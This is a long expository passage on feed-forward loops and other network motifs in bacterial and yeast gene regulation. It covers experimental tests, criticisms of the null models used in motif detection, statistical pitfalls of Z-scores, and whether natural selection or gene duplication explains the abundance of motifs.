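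The size of the effect is plausible too. In the equation above, a response time of 0.34 generations requires F to be about 2.4, and Mangan and colleagues found that deleting the gene for GalS raised expression 2.6-fold. The agreement is only rough because they made the deletion in a different strain and the equation leaves out the promoter's activity before the signal.

One limit of the experiment is that the loop accelerated a very small response. In steady-state measurements by Mangan and colleagues, *galE* activity was 0.4 units with glucose and 0.5 with mannose alone, with an error of about 0.1, compared with 4.7 when D-fucose was present. They suggest that the acceleration might let the cell quickly make the few proteins it needs to detect and take up galactose, in case any appears. They also note that GalS mainly regulates the operon in response to galactose itself.

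The third experiment was on flagella, the rotating filaments *E. coli* uses to swim. FlhDC (X) activates the gene for FliA (Y), and both activate the operon *fliLMNOPQR* (Z), which encodes parts of the flagellar motor. The effects of the two regulators add up, so the promoter behaves roughly like an OR gate. *A coherent feed-forward loop with a SUM input function prolongs flagella expression* (Kalir, Mangan and Alon, 2005) found no delay in the operon's expression when FlhDC became active. After FlhDC became inactive, expression continued for about an hour, roughly the time a cell needs to build a flagellar motor. In a strain without the gene for FliA, the operon shut down immediately. This is good evidence that the delay depends on FliA, but the deletion removes all of FliA's effects in the cell, not only its regulation of this operon.

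Alon's group compared the curves by eye. *Statistical model comparison applied to common network motifs* (2010) used the same data to formally compare FFL models with simpler models without the loop. The main measure was Bayesian evidence, the probability of the data under a model, averaged over the parameter values considered plausible in advance. This measure tends to penalise unnecessary flexibility. For arabinose, the evidence strongly favoured the FFL over the simpler model, but it was only about 15 times higher for the AND version than for the OR version, and two other measures favoured the OR version. For galactose, the evidence for the incoherent FFL was about 4,000 times that for the simpler model and 59 times that for the next best FFL, though from only 15 data points.

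For flagella, the evidence favoured the model without the loop. Adding explicit time delays improved the fit of the FFL, and one of the other measures then slightly favoured it. The researchers suspected that the model lacked another component. Their result shows that the standard FFL equations do not adequately describe this system, even though the wiring is right and the behaviour has the expected direction. The deletion experiment still shows that FliA matters, whichever equations are used.

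### Does the wiring determine the function?

The coherent loop delays the start of production if it has an AND gate and the end of production if it has an OR gate. The wiring diagram alone is therefore not enough to predict which delay will occur. *Multiple Functions of a Feed-Forward-Loop Gene Circuit* (Wall, Dunlop and Hlavacek, 2005) similarly argues from mathematical models that one loop can have several functions, depending on the strengths of its interactions and the signals it receives.

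Besides speeding up the response, the galactose loop, for example, can make expression highest at an intermediate signal, as *The incoherent feed forward loop can generate non monotonic input functions* (2008) reports. A stronger signal activates more X and so raises Z, but beyond some point it also produces enough Y to lower Z again. This affects steady levels rather than timing, so a bacterium could benefit from it even if speed made no difference.

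A loop's effect can also depend on conditions in the cell. *A Mixed Incoherent Feed-Forward Loop Allows Conditional Regulation of Response Dynamics* (Semsey, 2014) models the control of SodA, an enzyme that protects *E. coli* from superoxide, a harmful form of oxygen. An FFL that responds to iron and a separate system that responds to superoxide both regulate the enzyme. In the model, the loop allows a faster response to superoxide when iron is scarce than when it is plentiful.

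Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006) extended the objection in *Network motifs: structure does not determine function*. They modelled five variants of the bi-fan (two regulators that share two targets), based on examples in yeast. They gave each variant steady and pulsed inputs and varied the parameters over a biologically plausible range. The bi-fan had no characteristic behaviour, and different parameters and internal structures could produce opposite responses. They concluded that a network's connections reveal little about its function without measurements of rates or of behaviour over time.

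This conclusion is stronger for the bi-fan than for the FFL. In the bi-fan, both regulators act directly on both targets, so nothing in the circuit creates a difference in timing. In an FFL, one of the two paths runs through a protein that the cell has to make first. According to *Nonlinear delay differential equations and their application to modeling biological network motifs*, the essential behaviours of the FFL come from the difference in delay between its two paths and from the logic Z uses to combine them. The wiring provides the two paths but doesn't specify the logic or the size of the delay.

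*Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits* (Payne and Wagner, 2015) surveys every possible three-gene circuit in a model where each gene is either on or off and its next state depends on the current states of all three. Three genes have 2³ = 8 joint states, so each gene's rule has eight on-or-off entries. A circuit has 24 entries in total, which gives 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, possible circuits. Payne and Wagner found that circuits with the same wiring can produce many different patterns of gene expression, and that most patterns can come from more than one wiring. One therefore cannot generally infer a circuit's function from its wiring, or its wiring from its function.

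Their survey treats every logical rule as equally possible, though real promoters may use only a small and unrepresentative selection. It also defines function by the expression patterns a circuit can produce, whereas the claims about the FFL concern timing, which an on-or-off model represents only as a number of steps. Whether wiring determines function therefore depends heavily on what counts as a function.

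Ahnert and Fink (2016) focused on this choice in their reply, *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*. They also used on-or-off circuits of three genes, but measured more general properties. One was the variety of cycle lengths, where a cycle length is the number of steps a circuit takes before it repeats itself. The other was basin entropy, which measures how evenly the possible starting states divide among the different final behaviours. It is zero when every starting state leads to the same final behaviour. They found that structural properties of a motif, such as whether it contains feedback loops or FFLs, predict both measures. Wiring can therefore limit the kinds of behaviour available to a circuit without determining which one occurs.

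An FFL without self-regulation can't oscillate by itself under a constant signal or permanently remember a past signal, because both require feedback. If X stays constant, Y settles at a steady level because nothing else in the loop affects it. Z then depends on two constant quantities, so it settles too. This is true of every combination of signs, gates and thresholds.

The signs of the edges further narrow what a feed-forward loop can do. *The Dynamics of Inducible Genetic Circuits* reports that the loop's architecture typically determines whether the response is delayed or accelerated, while the size of the effect depends on whether the signal goes up or down. In the two type-1 loops above, the signs determine whether the response is delayed or accelerated. The gate of the coherent loop determines whether the delay comes at the start or the end, and the thresholds and rates determine how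 long it lasts. The 13 three-node types that Milo and colleagues counted don't include signs, gates, thresholds or rates. The feed-forward pattern they found in excess therefore has no single function, although particular versions of it do.

The three measured systems each behaved broadly as predicted, which establishes that loops of the two common types can do what the equations predict in a living cell. This is sometimes offered as an answer to the sceptics, but Ingram and colleagues, and Payne and Wagner, did not deny it. The researchers also made their predictions knowing the signs and how each promoter combines its inputs, and three systems can't show how most FFLs in *E. coli* behave.

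In *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms* (2013), the philosophers Arnon Levy and William Bechtel defended this style of explanation, using network motifs as their example. They argue that when the pattern of connections matters, a good explanation can leave out what the parts are and what each one does, details that philosophers of biology often consider necessary, and show how anything with that pattern will behave. For instance, the equations for the incoherent loop don't specify what Y is made of. Mangan and colleagues mention an incoherent loop in mammalian cells that uses a microRNA, a short RNA molecule that reduces the production of particular proteins. The same reasoning applies to this loop if the microRNA builds up slowly and then represses Z.

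The explanation covers both bacterial and mammalian loops and identifies which changes would abolish the behaviour. In the galactose system, the group could predict that removing a binding site would slow the response, without a detailed account of how GalS blocks RNA polymerase. But the explanation holds only where its assumptions hold. The graph that explains the delay includes signs, a gate and a threshold, so it is considerably less abstract than the one used for counting, and even this graph omitted something relevant to the flagella data.

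### What happens when loops share genes?

The equations leave out anything else that acts on the FFL's three genes, and in *E. coli* something else usually does. *Aggregation of topological motifs in the Escherichia coli transcriptional regulatory network* (Dobrin, Beg and colleagues, 2004) reports that 41 of 42 FFLs fell into six clusters, in which each loop shares at least one gene or edge with another. Of 209 bi-fans, 208 fell into two clusters. Combining both kinds of motif merged nearly all of them into a single large cluster.

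This cluster contained 250 of the 467 edges in the main connected part of the network. When Dobrin and colleagues removed these edges, that part broke into 29 small pieces. When they removed 250 edges at random, a large connected part remained. The motifs thus make up much of the core of the network. They also noted that two clusters with very similar wiring can differ in how they connect to the rest of the network. The flagella cluster has few links to it, whereas the cluster that controls the switch between growth with and without oxygen has many. They inferred from this that the two might behave differently, but they did not measure or simulate any dynamics.

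Gorochowski, Grierson and Di Bernardo (2018), in *Organization of feed-forward loop motifs reveals architectural principles*, asked whether this sharing results simply from having many loops. They counted the nodes shared by each pair of FFLs in a network, added up the counts, and divided the total by the largest total possible, which is two per pair. For example, three loops whose pairs share one, one and two nodes score (1 + 1 + 2)/(2 + 2 + 2) = 4/6. They compared each network with random networks containing the same number of FFLs. In all the biological, social and engineered networks they studied, the loops shared more nodes than in the random ones.

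Two coherent FFLs can share nodes in 12 ways. In the transcription networks of *E. coli* and yeast, two of these arrangements made up 80 to 90% of such pairs. In one, a single X controls two separate pairs of Y and Z, as CRP does for several sugars. In the other, the same X and Y control several targets.

Feed-forward loops that share X, or both X and Y, can still each work as the equations predict. If two loops share only X, each has its own Y and its own delay. If they also share Y, their targets can still have different thresholds. Suppose two targets have AND gates and thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5 of Yst. In cells that divide hourly, the first switches on after 19 minutes and the second after 60, but production of both stops as soon as X becomes inactive. The cell can therefore use just two regulators to make several proteins in a fixed order.

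Other connections are more likely to change a loop's behaviour. Another transcription factor may act on Y or Z, and Z may affect the signal. The galactose loop has both kinds. GalR also represses *galETK*, and the enzymes from that operon break down the galactose that inactivates GalS. GalS also represses its own gene. The operon still responded faster than the controls, and Mangan and colleagues concluded that motifs may often keep their own dynamics inside a larger network. However, their experimental conditions kept some of these connections inactive. They observed the fast response without galactose, so the enzymes had none to break down.

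A transcription factor bound to one promoter is unavailable to others, so additional targets can weaken its effect on the existing ones. The wiring diagram doesn't show this effect. Mangan and colleagues had to consider it because their method put about ten extra copies of the promoter into each cell. GalS has an estimated 100 or more active pairs of molecules per cell, so ten extra binding sites should matter little. LacI has only about ten active units per cell, so extra copies of the promoter it represses measurably weaken repression.

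Simulations suggest that a motif's role may become harder to isolate as its network performs more complex tasks. Gorochowski and colleagues describe a study in which Burda and colleagues evolved simulated gene networks to perform chosen tasks. Each motif had a separate function when the task was simple, but for more complex tasks the motifs worked as parts of a larger system, and the researchers could understand each one only in that context.

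In *Emergence of dynamic properties in network hypermotifs*, Adler and Medzhitov (2022) examined hypermotifs, which are larger circuits made of joined motifs. They searched biological, neuronal, social, linguistic and electronic networks for combinations of motifs that occurred preferentially, and used mathematical models to study what these combinations do. They concluded that motifs join in ways that preserve some of their independence but also produce new properties.

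Self-regulation of Y can change what an FFL does. If Y represses its own gene, it can reach its steady level sooner, which alters the loop's delay. If Y activates its own gene strongly enough to stay on without X, the first long signal switches Y on permanently. With an AND gate at Z, even brief later signals then produce Z immediately, so the loop no longer filters them out. With an OR gate, Z stays on after the first signal has ended. A program that ignores self-regulation would count the same motif in each case, because the FFL's three original edges are still present.

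Joining two FFLs end to end can have a similarly large effect. Suppose an incoherent loop produces a pulse of protein, and this protein is the X of a coherent loop with an AND gate. The final gene switches on only if the pulse from the first loop outlasts the delay of the second, so predicting whether it will requires the parameters of both loops. According to Mangan and colleagues, cascades of incoherent and coherent type-1 loops control spore formation in the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*.

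## Do motif counts survive a different random comparison?

The feed-forward loop (FFL) is more common in *E. coli*, yeast and the neurons of the worm *C. elegans* than in random networks with the same degrees. Many researchers took this excess as evidence that evolution had favoured the loop for its function. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues objected that processes without such selection can also make a network differ from its randomised versions, and that the standard test can't distinguish between these explanations.

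### Neurons that connect to their neighbours

The worm's neurons lie in clusters, and neighbouring neurons are more likely to connect than neurons at opposite ends of the body. After many edge swaps, the chance of a connection no longer depends on distance. If the real network has more feed-forward loops (FFLs) than its randomised versions, the excess could therefore come from the neurons' layout or from selection.

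To test whether layout alone can produce motifs, Artzy-Randrup and colleagues built a toy network of 900 nodes on a 30 × 30 grid. They placed edges at random, with a probability that fell with distance along a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve, and no rule favoured any pattern. They compared the toy network with 2,000 degree-preserving randomisations. The FFL, bi-fan and bi-parallel, which Milo and colleagues had reported as motifs in the worm, all had Z-scores above 2. The toy network's profile across all the three-node patterns was reasonably similar to the worm's. This happens because if X connects to Y and Y connects to Z, all three probably lie close together, so X is likely to connect to Z too.

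A Z-score of 2 is weaker than the P < 0.01 that Milo and colleagues required, but the worm's excess of FFLs was also modest. The toy network shows that the test can come out positive without selection on motifs, so rejecting the null model doesn't identify the cause of the deviation. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues did not claim that the network was a realistic model of the worm, and it doesn't prove that layout produced the worm's motifs.

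Distance is only one possible cause. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues also grew networks by preferential attachment, in which each new node tends to connect to nodes that already have many connections. When every edge pointed from the older node to the newer one, the FFL was significantly more common than in the randomised networks. When the edges pointed in random directions, it was significantly rarer. Someone who saw only these results might wrongly conclude that selection had favoured the FFL in one network and opposed it in the other.

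The objection to the null model for food webs is that ecologists already know animals don't choose their prey at random, so they learn little from a test that rejects random choice. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues also questioned the grouping of networks into superfamilies by similar motif profiles. If a null model is reasonable for gene networks but wrong for neural ones, the two may appear similar only because both were compared with that model.

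### How many motifs does geometry produce?

*Science* printed a reply from Milo's group alongside the comment by Artzy-Randrup and colleagues. Two members of the group, Itzkovitz and Alon, in *Subgraphs and network motifs in geometric networks*, also calculated how many copies of each pattern layout alone would produce. They placed N nodes on a regular grid and linked them with a probability that falls with distance. On a two-dimensional grid with a Gaussian curve of width R, and an average of k outgoing edges per node, the expected number is

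FFLs ≈ N k³ / (6πR²)

If edges ignore distance, the expected number of FFLs is only about k³, the same as (E/N)³ for the simple random network. The spatial layout therefore multiplies the count by N/(6πR²), which is about 5 on a 30 × 30 grid with R equal to three grid steps. With two outgoing edges per node, the spatial network would have about 42 FFLs and the random one about 8.

The factor grows with N, so the number of FFLs in a spatial network rises in proportion to its size, while the number in its randomised versions stays about the same. Milo and colleagues had found the same contrast when they cut pieces of different sizes from the *E. coli* network. The contrast by itself is therefore not a sign of function.

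Itzkovitz and Alon thus confirmed the objection's central point, that layout alone can produce motifs. But they argued that layout doesn't fully account for the motifs in real networks. In a large spatial network, all seven three-node patterns in which every pair is linked should be motifs, but in most real networks only some of them are.

Edge direction provides another test. If only distance matters, each edge of a triangle is equally likely to point either way. Of the 2³ = 8 ways to direct three edges, two give a feedback loop and six give an FFL. There should therefore be three FFLs for every feedback loop, regardless of the distances, but the full worm network has 22 for every feedback loop.

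This ratio assumes that the network has no hubs, so it is less decisive than it looks, as Itzkovitz and Alon acknowledged. Hubs raise the ratio because an FFL needs a node with two outgoing edges and a feedback loop doesn't. The ratio also rises when edges tend to point one way, and feedback loops are impossible when all of them do. Itzkovitz and Alon modelled the worm's network as a line of nodes with this tendency because its signals travel from sensory neurons, which are mostly in the head, to motor neurons.

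To remove the effect of hubs, they compared two four-node patterns whose nodes have the same numbers of incoming and outgoing edges. The two patterns should occur in a ratio of 2 to 1 if direction doesn't matter, and 0.8 to 1 if all edges point the same way. The ratio in the full worm network was 0.84 to 1, close to the second prediction. When they kept only strong connections (at least five synapses, or contacts between neurons), the ratio was 0.08 to 1, which fits neither prediction.

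Itzkovitz and Alon attributed this mismatch to further optimisation for biological function. The null model is better than before, but the inference has the same weakness. A row of nodes with a directional bias is a crude model of a worm, and it may fail for reasons unrelated to function. For instance, it can't explain why so many of the worm's neurons connect in both directions. Still, the calculations show that proximity and direction together reproduce several features of the full network, which weakens the case that selection favoured the worm's FFLs individually.

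### Other mismatched comparisons

Chemical reactions can have a similar effect to distance. Suppose a reaction turns substances A and B into C and D, and a researcher draws an edge from each starting substance to each product. The edges A → C, A → D, B → C and B → D then form a bi-fan. Swapping individual edges breaks up these bi-fans, so the real network will tend to have more of them than its randomised versions, even if the reactions are arranged at random.

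*Artefacts in statistical analyses of network motifs* (2012) sets out a general framework for such problems and applies it to metabolic networks. In the *E. coli* network, removing artefacts one after another greatly changed which patterns stood out and made the results functionally more plausible. *Stability from Structure* also reports that the choice of null model significantly changes the results for metabolic networks. When the edges in the random networks were placed without regard to degrees, many scores were infinite, because the formula for Z divides by zero if a pattern's count is the same in every random network.

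Bénichou, Masson and Vestergaard (2023), in *Compression-based inference of network motif sets*, tested what happens when a network is compared with the wrong null model. They generated networks from four null models, so any motif they found would be spurious. The models fixed either the total number of edges or the degree of each node, with or without also fixing the number of two-way connections. When they tested a network against the model that had produced it, they found almost no motifs. When they used the wrong model, they could find spurious motifs even with a strict correction for the number of patterns tested. The same mismatch can occur with a real network, because nobody knows the model that produced it.

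### Four Z-scores for one finding

The *E. coli* network contains only four of the 13 three-node patterns: the FFL and three open patterns (the chain, one node with two targets, and two nodes with a shared target). Ginoza and Mugler (2009), in *Network motifs come in sets*, noticed that the Z-scores of the open patterns were equal, or very close, to the negative of the FFL's. They found that a swap that breaks an FFL usually creates one of each open pattern.

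The reason is the same as for the chains in food webs. Swapping preserves each node's degrees, so the number of pairs of outgoing edges is fixed too. Each FFL contains exactly one such pair and, if no two nodes regulate each other, the remaining pairs are open, which gives

open pairs of outgoing edges = constant − number of FFLs

The same is true of pairs of incoming edges, and of chains if there are no feedback loops. So the shortage of open patterns is not additional evidence that the FFL matters.

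In *Intrinsic limitations in mainstream methods of identifying network motifs in biology* (2020), Fodor, Brand and colleagues measured a correlation of −0.999 between the numbers of FFLs and these open pairs in randomised versions of a larger *E. coli* map. Ginoza and Mugler had called such correlations artefacts of the randomisation algorithm. Fodor and colleagues showed that they can occur even if the algorithm samples perfectly, as the equation implies. *Motifs in Triadic Random Graphs based on Steiner Triple Systems* (2013) also found strong correlations between patterns across many separate random networks, though not all of these correlations matched Ginoza and Mugler's.

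These correlations also affect the superfamilies. Z-scores of 10 for the FFL and −10 for each open pattern give a significance profile of 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and so do scores of 3 and −3. Two networks that contain only these four patterns will therefore have nearly identical profiles if both have an excess of FFLs, however different they are otherwise. Some of the similarity between transcription networks probably results from this arithmetic. The bi-fan result is more independent, since Ginoza and Mugler found no especially strong correlation between the bi-fan and any other four-node pattern in *E. coli* or yeast.

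### Sampling errors and extreme probabilities

The test also assumes that the program picks every network with the required degrees with equal probability. Suppose there are only three such networks, A, B and C, and that one swap turns A into B and another turns B into C. A program that records a network after each successful swap will record B half the time and A and C a quarter of the time each. To record all three equally often, the program must also record the unchanged network again after each failed swap.

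*Auditing bipartite motif interpretations* (Shao, 2026) reports finding this error in Shao's previously released code. Correcting it changed the Z-scores by at most 0.27, whereas two runs with different random seeds differed by 0.66. The bias was harmless in this case, but the difference between runs shows that Z is only an estimate.

The results can vary far more if successive random networks are too similar. Fodor and colleagues ran the same swapping program four times on an *E. coli* network with 1,620 nodes and 3,885 edges, generating 10,000 random networks each time. For one pattern, the estimated P ranged from 0.011 to 10⁻²⁹. The program made only a limited number of swaps between recorded networks, so the 10,000 networks contained much less information than 10,000 independent ones would. Joining the edges' stubs at random and discarding every invalid network avoids the problem, but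 this is usually too slow for real networks.

Values such as 10⁻²⁹ come from converting Z to P, usually by assuming a normal distribution. If the number of FFLs in random networks instead follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 7, the chance of 40 or more is about 10⁻¹⁷. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives about 10⁻³⁵, which is too small by a factor of more than 10¹⁷, although 40 loops would be extraordinary under either distribution.

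The error can be much larger. Fodor and colleagues cite a study of protein interactions in fruit flies that reported Z-scores of up to 2,011.9. Under a normal distribution, this would mean a P of about 10 to the power of −879,000. But the real network is one of a finite number of networks with the same degrees, so P can't be smaller than 1 divided by that number. Fodor and colleagues calculated that P for this network must be at least 10 to the power of −20,538, so the normal approximation cannot be right. In some artificial networks, they found distributions of motif counts with several peaks, where a more extreme count can be more likely than a less extreme one.

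Small errors in P matter most when researchers test many patterns. More than 1.5 million six-node patterns are possible. If someone tests them all, one or two will reach a P of 10⁻⁶ by chance, so a real finding needs a much smaller value, perhaps 10⁻¹⁰. Researchers would need to generate about 10 billion random networks to observe events that rare directly. The problem is much less serious for the 13 three-node patterns.

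Fodor and colleagues also warn against confusing the number of copies of a pattern with its concentration, which is its share of all connected subgraphs of the same size. They constructed a network in which a pattern can be a motif by one measure only if it is unusually rare by the other. The two measures agree for the FFL in *E. coli* because each additional FFL replaces three open patterns, so the total number of three-node subgraphs falls by two and the FFL's share rises.

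Anchored motifs are a proposed repair for the test. A researcher picks one position in the pattern, such as X in the FFL, and counts the loops separately for each node that could occupy it. The distribution of each of these smaller counts is well understood, at least for three-node patterns and a simple null model, so P no longer depends on the normal approximation. The method also makes the correlations between patterns predictable. But it can't correct a null model that omits an important biological process.

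### Testing several patterns at once

An exponential random graph model (ERGM) includes several structural features at once instead of testing one pattern at a time. The probability of a network is

Pr(network) = (1/κ) exp(Σ θᵢ zᵢ)

where zᵢ is the number of copies of feature i, θᵢ is a parameter that the program estimates from the data, and κ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If θ for the FFL is 0.7, an edge that would complete one FFL has about twice the odds (e^0.7 ≈ 2) of an otherwise similar edge that would not. A positive θ means that the feature is more common than the other features in the model would lead one to expect.

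Stivala and Lomi (2020) used this method in *Testing biological network motif significance with exponential random graph models* to address a version of the spatial objection. Proteins in the same part of a cell are more likely to meet, so location might explain why protein interaction networks contain so many triangles. In a network of 11,517 human proteins, those in the same location did interact more often, but adding location to the model reduced the triangle parameter only from 1.70 to 1.69. This suggests that location explains little of the excess, though only 53% of the proteins had a recorded location and the model used a single location for each.

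An ERGM fitted with simple triangle counts can put nearly all its probability on a very small set of networks. Stivala and Lomi therefore used weighted counts, which are more stable but harder to interpret as numbers of loops. Bénichou and colleagues add that only certain combinations of patterns are known to give models that software can fit reliably.

Bénichou and colleagues instead look for the shortest complete description of a network. Their program replaces a small subgraph with a single node and records what is needed to restore it. If the same pattern occurs often enough, this saves space. The total length, in bits, is

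length = −log₂ P(network | model) + length of the model's description

Each additional kind of motif lengthens the model's description. Naming one of the 9,576 patterns of three to five nodes takes about 13 bits, so a pattern has to save more than that to be worth including. The program accepts a set of motifs only if the total description is shorter than the best one without motifs. This accounts for the number of patterns tested and for their correlations. In simple cases, the probability of saving K bits by chance is at most 2^(−K), or about one in a thousand for 10 bits.

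With this method, Bénichou and colleagues found no motifs in eight wiring maps of the head ganglia of the worm *C. elegans*, from hatching to adulthood. The shortest description of each map used only its degrees and number of two-way connections. They did find motifs in the full nervous system of 309 neurons, where motifs shortened the description by 286 bits, and in maps of the whole animal, where they shortened it by more. They doubt that the smaller size of the head maps explains the difference, because size had no significant effect on detection in their simulations.

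They also applied the method to fruit flies, a sea squirt larva and a marine worm. The most common motifs across all the maps were groups of three or five neurons in which every neuron connects to every other in both directions. The FFL was therefore not the main pattern. Such dense groups might also be expected if neurons connect to nearby neurons. The program chooses among four null models, but none includes distance, so it could still identify spatial clustering as motifs.

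Another difficulty with using this method on transcription networks is that the program doesn't allow the subgraphs it replaces to overlap, and nearly all the FFLs in *E. coli* share a node with another FFL. For example, it could replace only one of the seven loops that share FNR and ArcA. It might therefore miss an excess that consists largely of overlapping loops.

### A robust deviation without a clear cause

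Even with a good null model and a careful sampler, the cause of a deviation may be uncertain. Shao examined this problem in a network with 637 edges between 17 tourists and the 80 sites in Kyoto that they could visit and rate. The network is bipartite, meaning that edges only link tourists to sites. In 84.7% of its three-node patterns, one tourist had visited two sites. The degrees alone determine this share. A tourist with d visits always contributes d(d − 1)/2 such patterns, so the count is the same in every degree-preserving randomisation and Z is undefined.

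Two four-node patterns can vary. In one, two tourists visited the same two sites, and its count was close to the random average, with a Z of about 1. The other is an open path, in which the tourists share only one of the two sites. There were 2,243 fewer open paths than expected, giving a Z of about −5.8. This shortage remained when any one tourist was left out, so one person's habits don't explain it. The shortage was only 2.4% of the expected number, which shows that a large Z-score doesn't require a large difference.

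An exact equation splits the number of open paths into two parts:

open paths = Σ (dₜ − 1)(dₛ − 1) − 4 × closed squares

The sum runs over all edges, and dₜ and dₛ are the degrees of the tourist and the site. A closed square is two tourists who both visited the same two sites. The sum depends on the extent to which active tourists visit popular sites. At first glance, the sum accounts for 64.4% of the shortage and closed squares for the other 35.6%.

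Shao argues that these percentages don't identify the cause. In the random networks, the two parts rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.968. The real value of the sum was also lower than in any of the 500 random networks, so there were no examples of how many closed squares to expect at that value. Depending on which tourist was left out, the first part's share ranged from 36.6% to 116.5%, and leaving out the two most active tourists reduced it to 15.1%. The shortage also weakened when Shao counted only visits with higher ratings, as Z went from −6.1 to −1.4.

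This is one small network with nearly half of all possible edges present, compared with about 0.3% in *E. coli*, so the percentages are not evidence about gene regulation. But the attribution problem could arise for any motif whose count depends on several features that change together, even when the evidence against the null model is strong.

### The loop in transcription networks

The FFL excess in transcription networks depends less on the choice of null model than the worm's does. The spatial objection doesn't apply directly, because a transcription factor can diffuse to distant genes. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues themselves wrote that a null model based on spatial clustering would be unsuitable for these networks. Ginoza and Mugler obtained similar results with three randomisation algorithms. Despite their criticism, they concluded that *E. coli* has significantly more FFLs than almost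 any commonly used null model would produce.

Self-regulation doesn't explain the excess either. *DIA-MCIS. An Importance Sampling Network Randomizer for Network Motif Discovery* (2007) compared randomisations that kept each gene's self-regulation with ones that did not. The choice changed the counts in both *E. coli* and yeast and changed whether some patterns qualified as motifs, but the FFL qualified either way.

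The network's direction, from master regulators down to ordinary genes, isn't enough to explain why it has 40 FFLs. If feedback loops are impossible, every triangle has to be an FFL, but more than 80% of the randomised networks had no feedback loops anyway. The randomised networks averaged about seven FFLs overall, so those without feedback loops can't have averaged more than 7/0.8, or about nine.

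Stivala and Lomi's ERGMs are the most demanding of these checks. They fitted four models to the 2002 *E. coli* network, all accounting for the number of edges, uneven degrees, two-step paths, and genes with no regulators or no targets. Three also included self-regulation in some form. The FFL parameter was between 2.8 and 3.1, and all four 95% confidence intervals excluded zero. Stivala and Lomi also found an excess of FFLs in yeast, and confirmed that other features of the network can explain why feedback loops are rare.

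However, the intervals were wide, running from 0.55 to 5.6 in the model with a separate parameter for self-regulation. Judging by their widths, the four estimates are only about 2.4 to 3.1 standard errors above zero, compared with the original Z-score of 10. The two scales measure different things, but the comparison is a good reason not to treat that Z-score as a measure of certainty.

All these models describe the finished network rather than how it grew, so the preferential-attachment example remains the part of the 2004 objection that applies most directly to transcription. In that example, a network whose older nodes always pointed to newer ones had hubs, no feedback loops and more FFLs than expected, much like *E. coli*, without selection for any motif. Real genomes don't grow by exactly this rule, but they do grow, largely by duplicating and altering existing genes, and a null model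 used to test for selection would have to include that process.

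## Did natural selection produce the motifs?

The excess of feed-forward loops (FFLs) in *E. coli* and yeast has three possible explanations. The first is common descent, in which gene duplication copied a few ancestral loops. The second is convergence, in which loops arose separately from unrelated genes and natural selection kept them because they were useful. The third is that processes such as gene duplication and mutation produce loops as a by-product, whether or not the loops are useful. These explanations can be combined; for example, mutation may create a loop that selection then preserves.

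### Are the loops copies of each other?

Cells occasionally duplicate a gene, and the two copies then evolve separately. If a cell duplicates all three genes of an FFL, it may end up with two loops. Conant and Wagner (2003), in *Convergent evolution of gene circuits*, looked for traces of such copying. They counted two loops as related if their X genes were duplicates of each other, and likewise their Y genes and their Z genes. To identify duplicates they used BLASTP, a program that searches for similar protein sequences. They then sorted the loops into families and calculated an index of common ancestry:

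A = 1 − C/n

Here n is the number of loops and C is the number of families. If no loops are related, every loop is its own family and A is 0. If all the loops descend from one ancestor, C is 1 and A is close to 1 in a large network.

Yeast has many duplicate genes, so some circuits will look related by chance. Conant and Wagner estimated how many by permuting the data.

| Organism | Circuit | Number | Families | Families expected by chance |
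|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast | FFL | 48 | 44 | 46.8 ± 1.9 |
| Yeast | Bi-fan | 542 | 435 | 469 ± 38 |
| Yeast | Chain of three regulators | 33 | 33 | – |
| *E. coli* | FFL | 11 | 11 | – |
| *E. coli* | Bi-fan | 27 | 27 | – |

Of the 48 yeast FFLs, 43 had no relatives and the other five formed one family. That family was only marginally larger than expected (P = 0.05), and it disappeared when Conant and Wagner used the strictest threshold for accepting a regulatory interaction. Of the 18 types of circuit they studied in yeast, 15 had no related circuits. A regulator was hardly more likely to take part in an FFL if one of its duplicates did (42%, compared with 38% for regulators in general).

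This is good evidence that yeast did not get its FFLs by copying whole loops. The evidence for *E. coli* is weaker, because Conant and Wagner had only 11 FFLs from it, while Shen-Orr and colleagues counted 40. The method also can't detect duplicates so old that their sequences no longer resemble each other.

Conant and Wagner concluded that natural selection made the circuits abundant, and that their repeated evolution "makes a strong case for their optimal design". They suggested that if evolution started over, it might produce much the same circuits. A comparison between species also supports their conclusion. Hahn, a biologist at the University of California at Davis, told Genome Biology (2004) that *E. coli* and yeast have the same kinds of motifs, but with different genes in them.

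### Does independent origin imply selection?

Biologists since Darwin have treated convergence as evidence of adaptation. Wu, Wang and Xu (2020), in *Convergent adaptive evolution*, call adaptation extremely difficult to prove and present convergence as one way of showing it. If several lineages facing similar pressures evolve the same trait, chance is a less likely explanation. But *Intrinsic cooperativity potentiates parallel cis-regulatory evolution* points out that convergence can also come from drift, which is random change in how common variants are, if the organism's properties allow only a few outcomes. A loop that forms easily will form many times from unrelated genes and pass Conant and Wagner's test even if it is useless.

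Conant and Wagner themselves noted that new regulatory interactions arise quickly, because transcription factors recognise short stretches of DNA. They saw this as raw material for selection, but it also makes accidental loops more likely. Xiong, Lancaster and colleagues (2019), in *Feed-forward regulation adaptively evolves via dynamics rather than topology*, calculated how often binding sites appear by chance. In their model, a transcription factor recognises a sequence of eight DNA letters and still binds weakly if two are wrong. A random eight-letter sequence has exactly two wrong letters with probability

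28 × 0.25⁶ × 0.75² ≈ 0.0038

where 28 is the number of ways to choose the two letters. The regulatory region of a gene offers 137 positions, each readable in two directions, so a given factor has about 0.0038 × 274 ≈ 1 weak site there by chance. Sites with one wrong letter, which bind more strongly, are about ten times rarer.

Gene duplication can create loops too. *Copies are key for gene networks* (Holding, 2004) reports Teichmann and Babu's estimate that duplication followed by divergence could account for up to 90% of the interactions in gene regulation networks. This is compatible with Conant and Wagner's result, because a cell can duplicate one gene in a circuit without duplicating the others.

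Suppose a transcription factor X regulates its own gene and ten others. Duplicating the gene for X creates a second factor, X′, which at first binds the same sites, so each factor regulates itself, the other factor and all ten targets. If mutations then stop X′ from regulating X, X still regulates X′, and both regulate the ten targets. The network has gained ten FFLs, with X′ in the position of Y, and 45 bi-fans, one for each pair of targets. The loops could form this way even if they did not filter signals or speed up responses.

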